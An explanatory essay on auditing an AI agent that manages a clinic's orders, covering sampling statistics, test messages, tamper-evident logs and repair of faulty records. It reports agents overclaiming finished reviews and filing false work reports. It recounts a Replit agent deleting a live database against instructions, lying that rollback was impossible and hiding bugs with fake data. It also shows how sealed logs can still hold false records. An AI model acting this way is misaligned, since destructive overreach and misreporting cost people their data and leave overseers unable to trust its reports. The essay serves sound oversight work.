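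Statements don't show whether the agent understands an unclear email. The auditor can test this with planted facts, which are messages whose correct entries the auditor already knows. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this method for file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Before running any agent, they hid defects in the files and listed the lines someone would need to read to find each one. They confirmed that a model with only the relevant files found the defect, that it reported nothing once they had removed the defect, and that every listed file was necessary. Without such checks, an agent may fail a test only because the test was impossible to pass.

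For the clinic, the auditor could write 20 emails from an invented supplier, including one that says "may reorder", one that changes the price of a single glove size, and one that cancels an order whose number is very similar to another's. The auditor writes down the correct entries first, then sends the emails to a copy of the system so that no real gloves are ordered. The copy should contain the whole order book, because search gets harder as similar orders accumulate. The auditor should ask the agent about the planted orders again after the next compaction and a few months later.

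### How many orders to check by hand

A person has to check some entries. Only someone who reads the manager's message can tell whether "gloves are down to 30 boxes" refers to order 1187 or 1178. Reading messages takes time, so the auditor checks a random sample.

If a share p of all orders is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen orders are all right is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

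p = 3 / n

If n random checks find no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Fifty clean checks put the upper limit at about 6%, and 300 put it at about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks. A vendor with only 200 has shown that the rate is below about 1.5%.

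Finding one error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n. The auditor should choose the sample size beforehand, because checking until the figures look good produces a limit that is too low.

Because the clinic has only 5,000 orders, the auditor can use a slightly smaller sample. If five orders were wrong, a random sample of about 2,250 would have a 5% chance of missing all five. Checking that sample would take 75 hours at two minutes per order. To be 95% sure that no order is wrong, the auditor would have to check 4,750. It makes more sense to have code compare every price and quantity with the supplier's data, and to use the manual sample for what code can't check.

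The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The clinic can measure the share they notice by mixing some deliberately wrong orders into a copy of the sample and counting how many the auditor finds.

An auditor can't find orders that were never entered by sampling the order book, so the auditor also needs a sample from the mailbox. If the clinic changes its model or prompts, a clean sample from before the change is little evidence that later entries are correct.

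### When errors come in batches

The 3/n rule treats each order as a separate piece of evidence. But if an agent shifts a column while editing a file, every price in that file may be wrong while the other files are fine. Checking 3,000 orders from a few files therefore reveals little about errors in the rest.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction for this, in the context of safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates. If the auditor checks m orders in each file, n orders are worth only about

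n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how strongly errors go together within a file. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if a file is always entirely right or entirely wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats the result as an approximation. For 3,000 clean checks, it gives these upper limits on the error rate:

| How the auditor chose 3,000 orders | Limit if ρ = 0.1 | Limit if ρ = 1 |
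|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 3,000 files | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 from each of 300 files | 0.19% | 1.0% |
| 25 from each of 120 files | 0.34% | 2.5% |

Since nobody knows ρ in advance, the auditor should check a few orders from each of many randomly chosen files or sessions, rather than many orders from a few. For failures that spoil a whole file, the effective sample size is the number of files checked.

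The right unit for an audit depends on what could cause errors in many orders at once. If the agent edits weekly files, the unit is the file. If it handles each morning's email in one session, the unit is the session, because an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows in that session. With about 250 sessions a year, the auditor can check a few orders from each.

### What agents report about their own work

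Having the agent check its own order book and report back would be much less work. Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models on a similar task. Each model had to review a collection of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and explain how it had done the review. All the files fitted into the model's context window. The researchers then compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened.

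In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never opened at least one of the files, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in one of these ways ranged from 59% with Claude Opus 5 to 96% with GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were no less likely to mislead. Making agents delegate parts of the work to other agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

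Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while those that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The researchers designed the tasks to require thoroughness because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates will therefore be lower for easy work, but checking a year of orders also requires thoroughness.

Reports from real projects are better but still unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from recorded coding sessions. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent reported that it had fixed a database by creating the missing tables, but its code had discarded every instruction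 to create a table because each one began with a comment. The user found out when the same errors came back.

Reports of success need the most checking. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that described partial completion or failure. If the clinic's agent says it couldn't match three invoices, that is probably true, but if it says all the invoices match, the clinic should have code compare them.

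Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than GPT-6 Astra when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector is good enough to help choose which reports a person should read, but it relies on an accurate record of the work.

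### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he could have lost recoverable data.

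This report of failure was clearly false, because the rollback succeeded, so the pattern in *AgentSWE* has exceptions. The agent had also falsely reported success earlier in the week. Lemkin said it had covered up bugs with fake data and lied about a test of the code. Most of the public account comes from his posts and screenshots.

After the deletion, the agent "admitted" that it had panicked. This admission is no better as evidence than its claim about the rollback, although it sounds more candid. A model generates an explanation of its past behaviour like any other text, and nothing checks it against what happened. When an agent apologises, the clinic should look at the database's log and rely on that rather than on the apology.

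Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent, but that wouldn't have been enough, since the agent could have repeated its answer. An attempt to restore the data settled the question. The clinic should test its backups every few months by restoring one to a separate copy and counting the orders in it.

According to Replit's documentation, its agent can no longer modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The clinic's auditor should look for the same arrangement, because read-only access protects the records even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction.

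### A seal on a false record

An auditor who doesn't trust the agent's account will check the harness's log. Many designs protect such a log with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash (the short check value described earlier) also depends on the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes or removes an entry, the hashes no longer match. A digital signature gives similar protection.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain makes a log trustworthy. They added one to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

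*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that checking signatures can't reveal an action the harness never recorded. The signed entries are the same as they would have been without the action, so they all still verify. One authentic entry can prove that an agent broke a rule, but proving that it never did requires independent records that would have shown a violation. Meeting a legal duty to keep logs doesn't by itself supply such records. Some builders of sealed logs acknowledge that their logs may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, says its system isn't meant to guarantee completeness.

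Records can also have gaps even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends several in one reply, it rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 out of 28 runs looked complete but lacked calls that the model had made. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

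Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and OpenHands, and required it to quote the code for each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had an append-only log written by the framework itself. A model from another company also found no such record. Claude Code wasn't included because its source isn't public.

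### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues then had three models and a group of people read records of coding tasks. The readers were good at working out what had been wrong with the code. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code.

Readers were much worse at noticing that a record was false. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, altered or added something in one place in each copy. Readers saw one record at a time and had to say whether anyone had changed it.

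| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the altered ones. Gemini caught more of them but also flagged 40% of the unaltered records. If one record in a hundred were altered, about 98% of Gemini's flags and about 91% of Sonnet's would be false alarms. Sonnet was no better at spotting large changes than small ones.

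The models also overstated the evidence for their answers. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark whether anything other than the agent's own words supported the answer. They marked answers as having such support 18 to 55 percentage points more often than was true. If a clinic uses a second model to audit the first one's log, the second model may therefore report that the log confirms an order when it has found only the first model's own statement.

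### Keeping a second log

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second log that the harness doesn't write. One program sits between the harness and the model and saves every request and reply. Another records each process the harness starts and each file it changes. Code then compares the two logs to find events the harness left out of its own log and entries it invented or altered.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it correctly detected that SWE-agent had dropped calls from 15 of them. An earlier test on other records found 109 of 115 alterations, but the original rules also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records. A clinic should expect to spend time adjusting the rules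 for its own harness too.

The second log needed about as much space as the records it checked. It also needs protection from the harness. In the strictest test, the researchers gave the two programs that write the log separate database accounts and let the harness connect to the outside only through the logging program. They also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched the second log exactly. If the clinic's administrator could alter both logs, the provider's copies would be the remaining way to check them.

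However, a second log only records what passed through, so if the supplier's email gives the wrong price, both logs will contain it. Dai and colleagues tested a related case in which a program changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The message log contained the false result, but the change could be detected from the process log, which had saved the failure code returned by the test program. For a purchase order, only the supplier or someone who counts the boxes can provide that kind of evidence.

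These coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so nobody has shown how the method performs over months. But the comparison is mechanical and doesn't depend on a reader's judgment, so it should hold up better than reading does. Models that were simply given the second log as extra reading didn't get better at naming the fault.

The clinic's email provider already keeps a second log of its messages, its supplier keeps one of its orders, and its bank keeps one of its payments. The clinic may need to add only a log of the model's requests and replies and the database's own log of changes, both stored where the agent can't write.

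### Finding the first wrong entry

On 2 April the supplier writes that XL gloves now cost €15.20 a box. The agent records this as the new price for all gloves. The entry passes the source check because "15.20" is in the email. In June the auditor compares the book with the supplier's statement and finds that the book lists order 1219, for 20 boxes in size M, at €304.00 instead of €287.00.

If the auditor corrected only order 1219, the next glove order would have the same error. Order 1219's link to its source leads back to the price entry of 2 April, the first wrong entry. Without that link, the auditor could rebuild the order book as it stood at earlier dates and compare each version with an old statement. They would need only about 13 comparisons to find one wrong event among 5,000 if they halved the period each time and had something to check each version against.

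Several other items in the clinic's records came from that entry. Order 1203, for 34 boxes, went to the manager for a signature with a total of €516.80 instead of the correct €487.90. The agent also wrote in its notes that glove prices had risen by 6%, and it asked another supplier for a quote.

### Tracing what came from it

Correcting a source doesn't correct the conclusions an agent has drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with simple yes-or-no facts about invented companies. When they corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the agent answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion. The longer they waited before checking a fact, the more conclusions the agent had drawn from the error, so frequent small audits are better than one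 large audit at the end of the year.

Existing memory products mostly don't do this tracing. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including Mem0 and Zep, after someone deleted or corrected an entry or a tool changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the entries derived from the old information were still available to the agent. The paper's own method first withdraws everything that came from the wrong entry. It then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, checks the results and puts back only those that pass. This keeps all outdated entries out of use, but only if the system has recorded what every entry was derived from. After corrections, the method could restore only 33% to 45% of the entries it tried to rebuild. The rest stayed withdrawn, which is better for an order book than keeping wrong entries.

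A system doesn't always need to record every link between a conclusion and the facts behind it. Suppose an order needs sign-off if it is above €500 or comes from a new supplier, and one order meets both conditions. If a correction brings the total below €500, the order still needs sign-off because the supplier is new. Chae and colleagues show that it is enough to record a set of facts that is sufficient for the conclusion, here either of the two, as long as the system rechecks all the conditions whenever a recorded fact changes. If the system recorded only facts that would change the conclusion on their own, it would record neither of these and would miss the error if both later changed.

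When a model chose which links to record, the links led to only about half of everything derived from a corrected fact in the longest chains, but to at least 95% of the entries that had become wrong. The same number of randomly chosen links reached about two thirds. But nearly every link mattered on questions where each step depended entirely on the previous one. A purchase order has few inputs, so the clinic can have code store all of them.

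Repair can also be too narrow. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces a faulty memory through an agent's reasoning, actions and later notes. It keeps whatever has independent support and repeats only the steps that affect the final answer. On 150 test cases, it produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a model judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the model-judged method, which repeated more of the work. Code can recompute an entire order book in seconds, so the clinic has little reason to recompute only part of it.

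### Correcting and rebuilding

The clinic corrects the entry of 2 April by adding a new event, and the auditor shouldn't edit the original. The new event records that the price of other sizes has remained €14.35 since 2 April, links to the entry it corrects, and gives the date in June when someone found the mistake. Orders 1203 and 1219 contain copies of the wrong price, so each needs a correcting event too. Code then rebuilds the table and recalculates both totals. The manager's signature for €516.80 stays in the log because she did sign for that amount.

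Code can't repair the note about a 6% rise, because a model wrote it. The clinic should withdraw the note, remove it from the search index and have the agent write a new one from the supplier's emails, not from the old note.

None of this undoes what has already happened outside the clinic's systems, as Wang and colleagues note about their own method. The other supplier has received a request for a quote, so someone will have to write and explain. If the clinic has paid too much, it must ask for a refund and record it as a new event.

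Afterwards the auditor should again compare every glove order since April with the supplier's statement. The auditor should also check everything else the agent entered in the session of 2 April, because errors often come in batches. The clinic can add the email about XL gloves to the planted test messages to find out whether the next model makes the same mistake.
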